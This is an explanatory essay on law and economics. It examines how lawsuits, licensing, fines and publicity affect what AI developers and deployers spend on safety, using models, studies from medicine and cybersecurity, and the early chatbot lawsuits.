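# How liability, licensing, fines and publicity shape firms' investment in AI safety

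## What safety capacity is and how a firm can be sanctioned

Firms that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) face four main kinds of punishment when their systems are unsafe. Injured people can sue them, a regulator can refuse them permission to sell, an authority can fine them, and journalists, researchers or officials can expose them in public. A firm that expects any of these has a reason to spend money on avoiding it. Most of the evidence on how much firms spend, and whether the spending makes anything safer, comes from older fields such as data protection, hospitals and accounting, because direct measurements of AI firms are scarce.

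Firms can spend money on safety capacity, which is the people, training and internal controls they use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Internal controls are standing procedures that check or limit what a firm does, such as pre-release tests, monitoring, sign-off rules and incident reporting. A developer is a firm that trains an AI model and offers it to others, and a frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, as a hospital or law firm might.

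At a developer, the people might be an evaluation team that tries to make a new model do dangerous things before release and reports the results. Training might teach engineers what counts as an incident and whom to tell, so that reports of odd behaviour reach someone who can act on them. A typical control is monitoring the AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that the developer runs on its own computers. A law firm that uses AI to draft briefs might take simpler measures, such as paying a reviewer to check drafts for invented citations, teaching its lawyers what the tool tends to get wrong, and forbidding anyone to file a brief until a named partner has signed it. These parts depend on one another. For example, a reviewer who cannot hold back a bad draft can only point out its errors.

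Tests of released products reveal only some of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of frontier developers. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. The audits would therefore cover how a company makes decisions as well as what it sells.

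### Four forms of sanction

The form of a sanction is the kind of penalty and what triggers it, as distinct from its size. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (1993), classifies legal methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which the law acts and who enforces it. His fuller account, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), separates three stages. The law can act before a dangerous act takes place, as when an authority refuses permission to run a nuclear plant. It can act afterward whether or not there was harm, as when an inspector fines a hotel that has no sprinklers but has never had a fire. Or it can make the injurer pay once harm has occurred. A regulator may combine these methods. For example, a restaurant cannot open until it passes inspection, and it may still pay a penalty later for unmarked exits.

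Shavell's scheme covers only legal methods, so it leaves out publicity. The table here includes publicity because firms fear it. The table also adds how large each sanction can get and how a firm can end it.

| | Lawsuit | Licensing | Fine | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After harm | Before release, or later by withdrawal of permission | After a breach of a rule, with or without harm | Before or after harm |
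| Trigger | An injury that the victim can trace to the firm | A missing approval or a failed test | A violation that an authority detects | A leak, news story or compulsory notice that draws attention |
| Who imposes it | Injured people, through the courts | A regulator | A regulator or a court | The press, customers, investors, or an agency that names firms |
| How large it can get | The whole harm and sometimes more, up to what the firm can pay | All sales of the product while the refusal lasts | The ceiling in the statute | No fixed limit, though usually small |
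| How the firm ends it | Settle, pay or win | Meet the condition | Pay and correct the breach | Fix the fault, or wait for attention to move on |

Licensing means any rule under which a firm needs official permission to release a product or carry on an activity. It is unusual in that the firm can end the sanction itself, as the last row shows. A developer that cannot sell a model loses money every day, but it can stop the loss by doing what the regulator asks, provided the regulator has said clearly what that is. A firm cannot end a lawsuit this way. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. With publicity, a firm may be able to limit its exposure. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022),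 in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, cite evidence that some firms announce a data breach on a busy news day, when fewer people will notice.

The four forms also overlap. Courts often treat a violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, so the conduct that led to a fine can also help a victim win damages. Either the fine or the damages award may make the news.

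### Why the trigger matters apart from the size

Suppose each form of sanction would cost a developer $10 million. The developer will invest in avoiding whatever triggers the penalty. If the trigger is harm, it gains by preventing harm in whatever way it thinks cheapest. If an authority fines firms that have no written risk assessment, the developer has a reason to file one, but little reason to make it good unless somebody competent reads it. A release test gives the developer a reason to prepare for that test. If it fears bad publicity, it will work hardest to prevent failures that would look bad in a newspaper, which may not be the dangerous ones.

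In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025) argues for lawsuits because other sanctions give firms too little reason to keep improving safety. Detailed rules give firms reason to meet the requirements but little reason to exceed them, and an approval system loses much of its influence once a firm has approval. Weil argues that liability continues to motivate firms because the next accident will also cost them money. Weil is an advocate who helped design a Rhode Island liability bill, and the argument is theoretical. It also assumes that harms will reach the courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

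The standard of liability also affects what triggers a sanction. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it caused however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence therefore makes proof of care valuable in itself, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies will reduce their legal liability instead of the risk of harm.

Shavell gives two reasons why the best trigger for a sanction varies from case to case. The first is knowledge. If the state cannot tell how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, it does better to wait and charge for actual injuries. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user does not, it should step in early. The second reason is how much the injurer can pay. Suppose an act gains a firm 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only after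 harm occurs would apply in one case out of ten, so it deters the firm only if the firm has at least 500 to lose. A certain penalty on the act itself deters a firm that has just 50. The expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its cost, therefore has to take account of what the firm can pay.

### Substantive and symbolic investment

If a document or a headline triggers the sanction, a firm will spend some of its safety money on appearances. Substantive investment reduces the risk itself, while symbolic investment mainly improves how the firm looks or its position in court. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), a study of data breaches at American hospitals, illustrates the difference with a burglar alarm and a window sticker that advertises one. The sticker may well deter burglars who see it. But many AI failures involve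 no intruder to deter, so symbolic measures probably protect even less against them.

The same safety purchase can be substantive or symbolic. Two evaluation teams may have the same salaries and job titles, but one can delay a release when it finds something bad, while the other writes a report that the firm posts on its website whatever the findings. Angst and colleagues say that nobody can measure the degree of symbolic adoption directly, and they treat it as a continuum. They therefore used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how the likelihood of a breach changed over time, and then examined which institutional characteristics went with each group. This method is ingenious, but it makes the label depend partly on the outcome it should help to explain.

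Bana and colleagues classify hires more simply, by occupation. They count cybersecurity hires as substantive and hires in law and public relations as symbolic. This rule is usable but rough. A privacy lawyer may persuade a firm to stop collecting data it does not need, which reduces risk as surely as a firewall does, and a firm may hire a security analyst mostly to show that it has one.

### How researchers measure investment

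Firms rarely let researchers see how much they spend on safety, and they have a reason not to disclose it. According to *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, a firm that publishes its security spending and then suffers a breach gives plaintiffs a figure they can call inadequate. Some researchers instead estimate security spending from general technology budgets. Even an honestly reported figure would leave out work that has no price. Headcount, the other obvious measure, does not show how much time or authority the staff have.

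Job postings are a popular substitute because anyone can collect them. Bana and colleagues used a database of about 200 million American postings from 2010 to 2020 to check whether a firm advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, used the share of British postings that ask for cyber skills. A posting shows that a firm wants to hire, but not that it has hired anyone. Postings also miss work done by contractors and retraining of existing staff, so these studies may understate what firms do. Postings are harder to use for AI safety because an advertisement for a research engineer often leaves unclear whether the work concerns safety.

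Another approach is to examine what firms do with their machines. Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured the age of the web server software at 213,810 American firms. Servers usually send their software version when a browser asks for a page, and the Internet Archive had stored these replies for years. Updates are normally free, so they don't show up in spending data, but they take effort because a site may have to go offline and old pages may need new code. The measure is imperfect because owners can alter or hide the version number, and because some firms pay an outside company to run the server, whose diligence then partly determines the software's age.

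Accounting offers a measure much closer to internal controls, since American law makes listed companies report serious weaknesses in their financial controls. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* treats repairs of such weaknesses in computer systems, along with appointments of technology executives, as signs that a firm has responded to a disclosure law. But companies do not always report their weaknesses. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of a weakness, so the weakness had certainly existed. Only a minority had reported it at the time, and the proportion fell over the years. A drop in reported weaknesses can therefore mean that controls have improved or that companies are reporting fewer of the weaknesses they have.

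Sources that cover more firms tend to give less detail about each one. *Construction and Analysis of a Large-Scale Firm-Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (Hajizada, Adams and Moore, 2024) uses a commercial database that lists installed security products at more than half a million companies. The database contains little information about firms' procedures or whether anyone uses the products properly. Outside scans cover many firms but don't reveal their controls, while insurers and others with inside data know more about far fewer firms. None of these sources records much about training, which may be the larger part of a deployer's safety capacity.

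### How a difference-in-differences study works

A rise in safety hiring after a new law does not show that the law caused it, since firms might have hired anyway. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change over the same time in a group it does not affect. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular design of its kind. The invented figures below are the average number of safety staff per firm in a state that passes a safety law and in a neighbouring state that does not.

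| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| State without it | 20 | 24 | +4 |

The estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (24 − 20) = 2 extra staff. Comparing staff before and after the law only in the state that passed it would have shown an increase of six, while comparing the two states only afterwards would have shown a decrease of eight.

The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, firms in the first state would also have added four people. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. However, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out, groups can move together before a law and still diverge afterwards for an unrelated reason. The method also assumes that firms did not act early.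 If they began hiring while the law was still a bill, the "before" figure is too high and the estimate too low.

A less obvious difficulty, which Renson and Westreich (2025) describe in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental*, is that the result depends on whether we compare growth in numbers or in percentages. Staff in the second state grew by four, which is also 20 percent. If the first state would have grown by 20 percent without the law, instead of by four people, it would have reached 12, and the law's effect is 4, twice the earlier answer. The data can't show which assumption is right. Renson and Westreich conclude that the method deserves no more trust in advance than other ways of analysing observational data, which seems fair. The choice of assumption matters most when the groups differ greatly in size, as in the data of Bana and colleagues, where firms that suffered a breach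 posted about 129 jobs a month and the rest about 11. Bana and colleagues also ran a model that works in proportions, which is a sensible precaution.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the arithmetic. Murciano-Goroff compared firms with headquarters in California with firms based elsewhere. California passed the first American breach notification law, which obliges a firm to tell people that it has exposed their personal data. But the law covered any firm with Californian customers, so some of the comparison firms also had reason to respond, which would shrink the estimate. Koutroumpis and colleagues had no unaffected group in Britain, so they compared industries with high and low exposure to enforcement. Bana and colleagues had an advantage because breaches happened at different firms in different months, so a rival explanation would have to fit many dates.

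Researchers have much less data on frontier developers because there are only a handful of them. A new law or public scandal also tends to affect them all at once, so there are usually no unaffected developers to fill the second row of the table.

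## How an expected sanction becomes a safety budget

Because there are so few frontier developers to observe, much of the argument about which sanction works best rests on economic models. Most of these build on the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the likely loss. He thought a useful theory of crime then needed no special account of psychological inadequacy or social breakdown. The assumption probably suits firms better than individual offenders, since firms employ people to make this comparison.

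Becker also asked how much enforcement the state should buy. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker’s Crime and Punishment* gives the total cost of crime as

D(O) + C(O, p) + b·p·f·O

where O is the number of offences, p the probability of catching an offender and f the penalty. D is the damage, C is the cost of catching people, and b is the part of the penalty that society as a whole loses. For a fine, b is close to zero because the money only changes hands. A higher probability of punishment requires more inspectors, while a higher fine requires only a new number in the statute. If firms respond only to the expected sanction, the state can therefore deter them cheaply by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, as long as they can pay.

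### A worked example

The same reasoning yields a safety budget once we know how spending changes the risk. Suppose a developer spends s million dollars a year on safety, and the yearly probability of a serious accident is

p(s) = 0.10·e^(−s/20)

These numbers are invented. With no spending the probability is 10 percent, and each extra million removes about a twentieth of whatever risk remains, so the first millions do the most good. An accident does $1,000 million of harm. If the developer expects to lose L million dollars whenever an accident happens, its expected yearly cost is s + 0.10·e^(−s/20)·L. The derivative of that cost is

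1 − (L/200)·e^(−s/20)

The 1 is an extra million spent on safety, and the other term is the expected loss it prevents. The developer keeps spending until the two are equal, which happens at s = 20·ln(L/200). If L is below 200, even the first million costs more than it saves, so the developer spends nothing.

For society, L is 1,000 because all the harm counts, no matter who suffers it. The best budget is 20·ln 5, or $32.2 million, which leaves a 2 percent chance of an accident. Halving that risk would cost another $13.9 million but prevent only $10 million of expected harm.

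The table shows the result of each sanction when the developer faces no other. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the cost to society is safety spending plus expected harm.

| Sanction | Safety spending | Accident probability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay everything | 32.2 | 2% | 52.2 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay 400 | 13.9 | 5% | 63.9 |
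| Publicity that costs 90 per accident | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Publicity that costs 300 per accident | 8.1 | 6.7% | 74.8 |
| Licence that requires spending of 25 | 25 | 2.9% | 53.7 |
| Fine of 1 for a missing document | 0, plus the document | 10% | 100, plus the document |

Full strict liability produces the best safety budget because the developer pays for exactly the harm it does. The court has to measure only the harm, and the developer can work out which precautions are worth buying. A developer that can pay only $400 million spends too little on safety. It stops at a budget of $13.9 million, where another $1 million would prevent $2.5 million of harm but save the developer only $1 million in damages.

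The same formula applies to publicity, with a smaller L. The first $1 million of safety spending lowers the probability of an accident by half a percentage point. If an accident would cost the developer $90 million in lost business, that spending saves it $450,000 on average, so it doesn't spend the money. If the loss would be $300 million, the first $1 million saves $1.5 million on average, and more spending is worthwhile until the safety budget reaches $8.1 million.

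A loss too small to affect a developer's safety budget on its own can still raise it when added to other losses. Suppose victims of a rich developer sue in only 40 percent of cases, so that it expects to pay $400 million per accident. A further publicity loss of $90 million would raise its safety budget from $13.9 million to $17.9 million. But publicity adds nothing if the accident has already bankrupted the developer, because it then has no business left to lose.

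Under a licence, safety spending no longer has to pay for itself through fewer accidents. If the developer would lose more than $25 million in revenue without the licence, it spends exactly $25 million on safety, because it gains nothing by spending more. The outcome is close to the best one here only because the regulator happened to choose a sensible number and could tell real safety spending from padding.

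The fine for a missing document does not affect the safety budget, because the amount does not depend on s and so drops out of the derivative. The developer writes the document if that costs less than the $1 million fine, and a $10 million fine would result in the same document.

The results depend on how well safety spending works. If it reduced risk half as fast, so that the 20 in the exponent became 40, the best budget for society would rise only slightly, to $36.7 million. However, the developer that can pay $400 million would spend nothing, because its first million would save it no more than $1 million. A limit on what developers can pay therefore does more damage when they know little about how to make their systems safer.

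### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general result behind the $400 million case. It shows that under strict liability, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets. A large firm can be judgment-proof too if its assets are small relative to the harm it might do. Whether frontier developers are in that position is an empirical question.

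A judgment-proof firm may also run a business that it ought to give up. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In our example, the developer with $400 million in assets expects to pay $33.9 million a year, $13.9 million for safety and $20 million in damages. It will therefore sell a product that brings in $40 million a year, even though its safety spending and the expected harm total $63.9 million.

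A developer that escapes suit in six cases out of ten has the same expected loss, and the same budget, as one that can pay only 40 percent of the harm. Economists often treated escaping suit and being unable to pay as synonyms, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. The distinction matters for the remedy. One of the main questions in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) is how to adjust a penalty when authorities catch only some violators. In the simplest case, a court could multiply damages by 2.5 to make up for the missing suits, which would restore the budget of $32.2 million, but this would not raise the budget of a developer that already cannot pay in full.

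One remedy Shavell considers is mandatory liability insurance. A judgment-proof firm like our developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because 60 percent of the premium on a $1,000 million policy would cover losses it would never have paid. If the law requires it to buy, the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe safety spending. If the insurer can, it sets the premium accordingly, and the developer spends $32.2 million, because up to that point each extra million lowers its premium by more than a million. If the insurer cannot, the premium is the same however much the developer spends on safety, so the developer spends nothing. The insurer foresees this and charges $100 million a year. The accident probability is then 10 percent, twice what it would be without insurance.

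Shavell thought insurers could easily check whether a firm had installed a safety device, but might not be able to tell how well it trained its operators. This is discouraging for AI, where much of a firm's safety capacity consists of what people do.

The state could instead admit only firms with enough assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Our developer could easily afford $20 million a year in expected harm, yet a rule requiring $1 billion in assets would exclude it. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), raises the same concern about both asset and insurance requirements. Courts can also extend liability to a parent company, which helps if the parent has its own money at risk and some control over what the developer does.

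### Negligence and hidden precautions

Suppose the court applies negligence instead, and sets the standard of care at the best budget of $32.2 million. The developer with $400 million can meet the standard and owe nothing, or it can spend $13.9 million and expect to pay another $20 million in damages. Meeting the standard is cheaper by $1.7 million, so the developer complies, and the accident probability falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. The developer has a stronger incentive to spend on care under negligence because the last million dollars needed to meet the standard removes liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes a payment slightly less likely.

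The improvement ends abruptly for a developer that can pay less than about $368 million. That developer does better to ignore the standard, and its budget drops from $32.2 million to about $12.2 million. The court also has to choose the standard well. If it demanded $40 million, the developer with $400 million would stop complying, while one that could pay in full would comply and overspend. Under strict liability, the court does not need to know the right level of care. These comparisons cover only incentives, as do those in Shavell (1980), where *Strict Liability versus Negligence* leaves out the cost of running the legal system and assumes that nobody minds risk for its own sake.

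Suppose the court can no longer see everything the developer does and can check at most $20 million worth of precautions, such as completed tests and the number of evaluators. The remaining $12.2 million of the best budget would pay for precautions the court cannot check, such as a more thorough search for problems by the evaluators. The court can then require only the $20 million it can check. A developer that spends this amount avoids liability and gains nothing by spending more, so it stops there, with an accident probability of 3.7 percent.

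Whether strict liability would do better depends on the developer's assets. If the developer can pay the full damages, strict liability makes it buy even the precautions a court can't see, because it pays for an accident whatever the cause. The developer with $400 million would spend only $13.9 million in total under strict liability, so a negligence rule improves on that even when the court sees only some of the precautions. Some monitoring also produces evidence against the firm that does it, which the developer may not want a court to see.

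### Liability and regulation together

According to Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, four factors determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Two of these, inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit, weaken liability, as the example has shown. A third, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because a court acts only after an accident, which at the best budget happens about once in fifty years, while a licensing authority has to check every developer every year.

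The remaining factor is who knows more about the risk. If another developer's accidents would do only $250 million of harm, its best budget is $4.5 million. But a regulator who cannot tell the two developers apart will require both to spend $25 million. Society would lose less if the low-risk developer spent nothing than if it spent that much. Liability avoids this mistake because each developer sets its budget using what it knows about its own product.

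Since each method fails for a different reason, there is a case for using both. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that doing so is generally better for society. In our example, a licence might require every developer to spend only $10 million on safety, with strict liability behind it. This would cost the low-risk developer little. A developer with no assets would have a 6 percent chance of an accident instead of 10 percent, and liability would still lead the rich, high-risk developer to spend $32.2 million. The arrangement works only if holding the licence is no defence in court, because if it were a complete defence, every developer would stop at $10 million.

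Another weakness of regulation alone, which Shavell pointed out in his 1986 paper, is that a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains. With the $25 million licence, that harm is about $29 million a year, and the developer has no reason to count it when deciding whether the product is worth selling.

### A model of AI release

The example assumes that everyone agrees about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than society. The developer has already designed an AI system and sells it over two periods to a population of identical households. Each user adds to a harm of unknown size that falls on the whole population. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or to a limited group (beta testing). A larger group is more likely to reveal something about the harm. In the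 second period, the developer can sell to everyone or withdraw the system.

Let v be the value of the system to one user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let h be the expected harm that each user causes to each of the N households. The developer suffers the same harm as a household if χ is 1, and none if χ is 0. Leaving aside the value of learning from a test, society gains from release if v is at least (N + χ)·h. The developer gains if v is at least χ·h, so without regulation it releases systems that do more harm than good.

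Liability for all of the harm adds N·h to the developer's costs and makes the two conditions identical, but only if the developer and society have the same estimate of h. An optimistic developer expects to pay less in damages and releases too much. In the worked example, a developer that puts the starting risk at 4 percent instead of 10 percent would spend $13.9 million under full strict liability, the same amount it would spend if it put the risk at 10 percent but could pay only $400 million. A regulator could instead charge developers in advance based on its own estimate of the harm, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are in order to pay less.

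The optimal policy has two stages. When uncertainty is high, the regulator limits how many people the developer can test on in the first period, then uses the result to approve full release or order withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a larger test than the limit allows and so sells exactly up to it. Requiring approval only for the final release would not be enough, because the developer could still do too much harm in the first period by "testing" on far more people than necessary, perhaps on everyone.

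Guerreiro and colleagues treat limited liability separately, assuming that a developer never pays more than its revenue in the same period. Liability then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any harm above the limit. The test followed by approval still works under this limit.

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), gave a different answer. In its model, everyone held the same beliefs, but the developer also chose how novel its system would be, and more novel systems were more uncertain. Approval alone failed, even if the regulator controlled release in both periods, because the developer had already built something too risky. Unlimited liability corrected every decision, including the choice of novelty, while limited liability did not. Compulsory testing combined with limited liability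 reached the optimum whenever a test was worth its delay, and the developer needed no approval. A test revealed the harm completely, so the developer knew before full release whether damages would wipe out its revenue.

The newer model leaves out the developer's choice of how novel a system to build. This is a serious omission for safety budgets, because developers also decide how much to spend on safety before the regulator has a system to examine. If the model included the choice of novelty, testing and approval would probably fall short again, and it would take some form of liability to influence what developers build. The 2026 result is therefore better evidence about when to release a system than about how much to spend on safety.

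Other assumptions in the newer model also favour the regulator. It measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the optimistic developer is wrong by assumption. It also assumes that tests have no fixed cost, that no industry lobby influences the decision, and that release is reversible. The paper says that if release were irreversible, the regulator should simply permit or forbid each system at the start. It accepts that liability does well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree.

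### What the models leave out

All these models treat a firm as one person who counts every future cost, but managers make the decisions, and they may not stay long. If the developer discounts the future at 10 percent a year, $1,000 million in damages paid ten years after an accident counts as about $386 million, and its safety budget under full strict liability is then only $13.1 million. Interest on the award could correct for the delay, but it would have less influence on a manager who expects to have left by then, unless the firm also holds back part of the manager's pay. Being refused a licence costs the firm revenue immediately, while the same manager is still in charge.

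The model also assumes a single developer, so no rival can overtake it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models release as a preemption game, in which a player can gain by moving before its rivals. Suppose safety work delays our developer's product, so that each $1 million it spends also loses it $1 million in sales to competitors. Its budget under full strict liability falls from $32.2 million to $18.3 million, and the developer that can pay only $400 million spends nothing. The lost sales are mostly not a loss to society, because customers buy a similar product elsewhere. A licence that delays all the rivals equally prevents these lost sales, while one that covers only some of them makes the problem worse. Competition could also increase safety spending if customers leave quickly after an accident. Where a developer and a deployer could both have prevented the accident,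 the law has to decide how to divide the loss between them.

Finally, the models assume that a firm's safety spending reduces only its own risk. This is roughly true of a guard or a sign-off rule, but not of research that other developers can read and use. Suppose there are five identical developers, and research by any of them lowers the accident risk of all five according to the same curve. The best total for society would be $64.4 million, which would reduce each developer's risk to 0.4 percent. Under full strict liability they would spend only $32.2 million in total. Once one developer has spent that much, further research no longer pays for any of them, because each counts only the accidents it would have to pay for itself. Higher damages could close the gap in principle, but only if each developer had to pay five times the harm it caused.

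## How lawsuits and damages reach the safety budget

In the worked example, the developer loses L million dollars as soon as an accident happens. In practice, a firm pays only after somebody notices the harm, finds a lawyer, obtains evidence, and settles or wins. Each of these steps reduces the firm's expected loss, and the loss that remains often gives the firm a reason to spend on something other than safety.

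### From an injury to a budget

Many injured people never sue, even when they know who injured them. For *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), Localio, Lawthers and colleagues examined New York hospital records and identified 280 patients harmed by negligent care, of whom eight filed a malpractice claim. Someone harmed by AI usually has more to prove, including which firm's model was involved and whether a choice by the developer caused the harm. The threat of a claim therefore does most to prevent failures that leave evidence. Chatbot conversations leave excellent evidence because the transcript is saved in the user's account.

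Developers can also escape liability when harm is spread over many people. If a faulty model costs ten million users $5 each, the total is $50 million, but no single user has a reason to hire a lawyer. Class actions and suits by state attorneys general exist partly for such cases. Contracts remove other claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that developers use contracts with business customers to disclaim responsibility and push it onto smaller firms. A developer may find it less expensive to strengthen its contracts than to improve its product. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so other people injured by the system can still sue.

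Once a case begins, the plaintiff can demand internal documents, so good records of tests and decisions help a firm if they show care. If they show doubts that nobody acted on, the firm would have been better off without them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures should require companies to investigate and document risks, or should count doing so as evidence of care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose safety documentation modelled on practice in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and healthcare, which would give courts a basis for judging a firm's conduct. Adding a safeguard after an accident carries less legal risk than keeping records, because American federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective.

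Once the parties are negotiating, good lawyers can still reduce the settlement, but safety work can't undo the accident. If a claim is worth $400 million, another $1 million spent on lawyers pays for itself if it lowers the settlement by 0.25%. Other developers learn little from a settlement whose terms stay secret.

A judgment is public and can establish what reasonable care requires, but it comes late. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 American malpractice claims and found an average of five years between injury and resolution. A frontier developer would have replaced the model several times by then. Unlike damages, a court order can require a specific control, which the firm must then pay for whether or not it saves money, much as it would under a licence.

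Liability insurance could give firms an earlier financial incentive to invest in safety, because they pay premiums before any accident happens. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums might influence firms more reliably than the speculative risk of a future lawsuit. This would require insurers to charge careful firms less, and firms to link the premium to the people who can reduce the risk. If the legal department pays the premium from a general fund, the engineers who decide how long to test a model may never hear about it.

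### Evidence from manufacturing and medicine

No one has measured how liability affects spending on AI safety. The closest evidence, from studies of research spending, patents and hospital safety, suggests that liability increases precaution in some settings but not others.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared a large sample of American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At average costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent, but at very high costs it reduced that spending. Most of the increase was in product research, as we would expect if firms were trying to remove defects from their designs. However, the firms also differed in many other ways, and industries that develop a lot of new products may also attract more suits.

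Galasso and Luo (2017) found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* that medical device patents fell by about 14 percent in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, relative to other states. A plausible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits are willing to pay for devices that help them avoid mistakes. If so, AI deployers who fear lawsuits can likewise fund safety research at their suppliers by paying for safer systems. But a patent count does not show how many of the lost inventions would have made patients safer.

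The same economists found the opposite effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap polymer used in the implants. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other polymer firms stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Patenting in implants then fell by roughly 36 percent relative to other medical devices.

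The DuPont case bears on proposals to extend AI liability to more firms. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers a model bill that would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain, so that a victim could collect full damages from any one liable firm. A rich cloud provider would then have a reason to check on the developers it serves. It might also stop serving small developers, including some careful ones.

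Malpractice studies come closer to measuring safety itself. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black used difference-in-differences to examine five American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Rates of preventable complications in hospitals generally rose compared with states that had no new cap. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers cannot sue but their family members can. Care for patients who could not sue cost about 5 percent less, with no measurable harm to their health.

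These results conflict less than they seem to. A soldier and a soldier's spouse are treated in the same hospital by the same staff, so both benefit from any training or checklist the hospital adopted because the spouse could sue. The military comparison can detect extra tests ordered for one patient, but it would largely miss internal controls that protect everyone. The state caps changed hospitals' overall liability, so the study of those caps is the better guide to safety capacity.

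### Chatbot suits and the safeguards that followed

The first AI lawsuits to be followed by a visible company response concern chatbots and young users. The chatbots are Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, a general assistant. The table lists the early suits alongside the safeguards for minors that the two companies announced.

| Date | Suit | Safeguard |
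|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces changes to its model for minors and a notice after an hour of use |
| 9–12 December 2024 | Two families sue Character.AI in Texas | Character.AI describes a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| March 2025 | | Character.AI begins sending parents a weekly activity report |
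| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches the controls |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| 20 January 2026 | | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages and applying teen settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors |

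The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but it can't show how much. Three days is too short to build a separate model, so Character.AI must have begun its teen model before the Texas suit, possibly because of Garcia's suit seven weeks earlier. OpenAI went from a promise to a working product in 34 days, fast enough to suggest that it was either already preparing the controls or suddenly gave them priority.

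AI companies faced other pressures around the time of the Raine suit. Forty-four attorneys general had written to them about children's safety the day before it was filed. The Associated Press report *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) describes a second letter, sent on 5 September by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have unusual powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI. OpenAI needed those two officials not to object to the restructuring it wanted, and the risk that they would may have worried it more than damages did. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies the following week. When Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, but as a defendant it was unlikely to credit the lawsuits even if they had influenced the decision.

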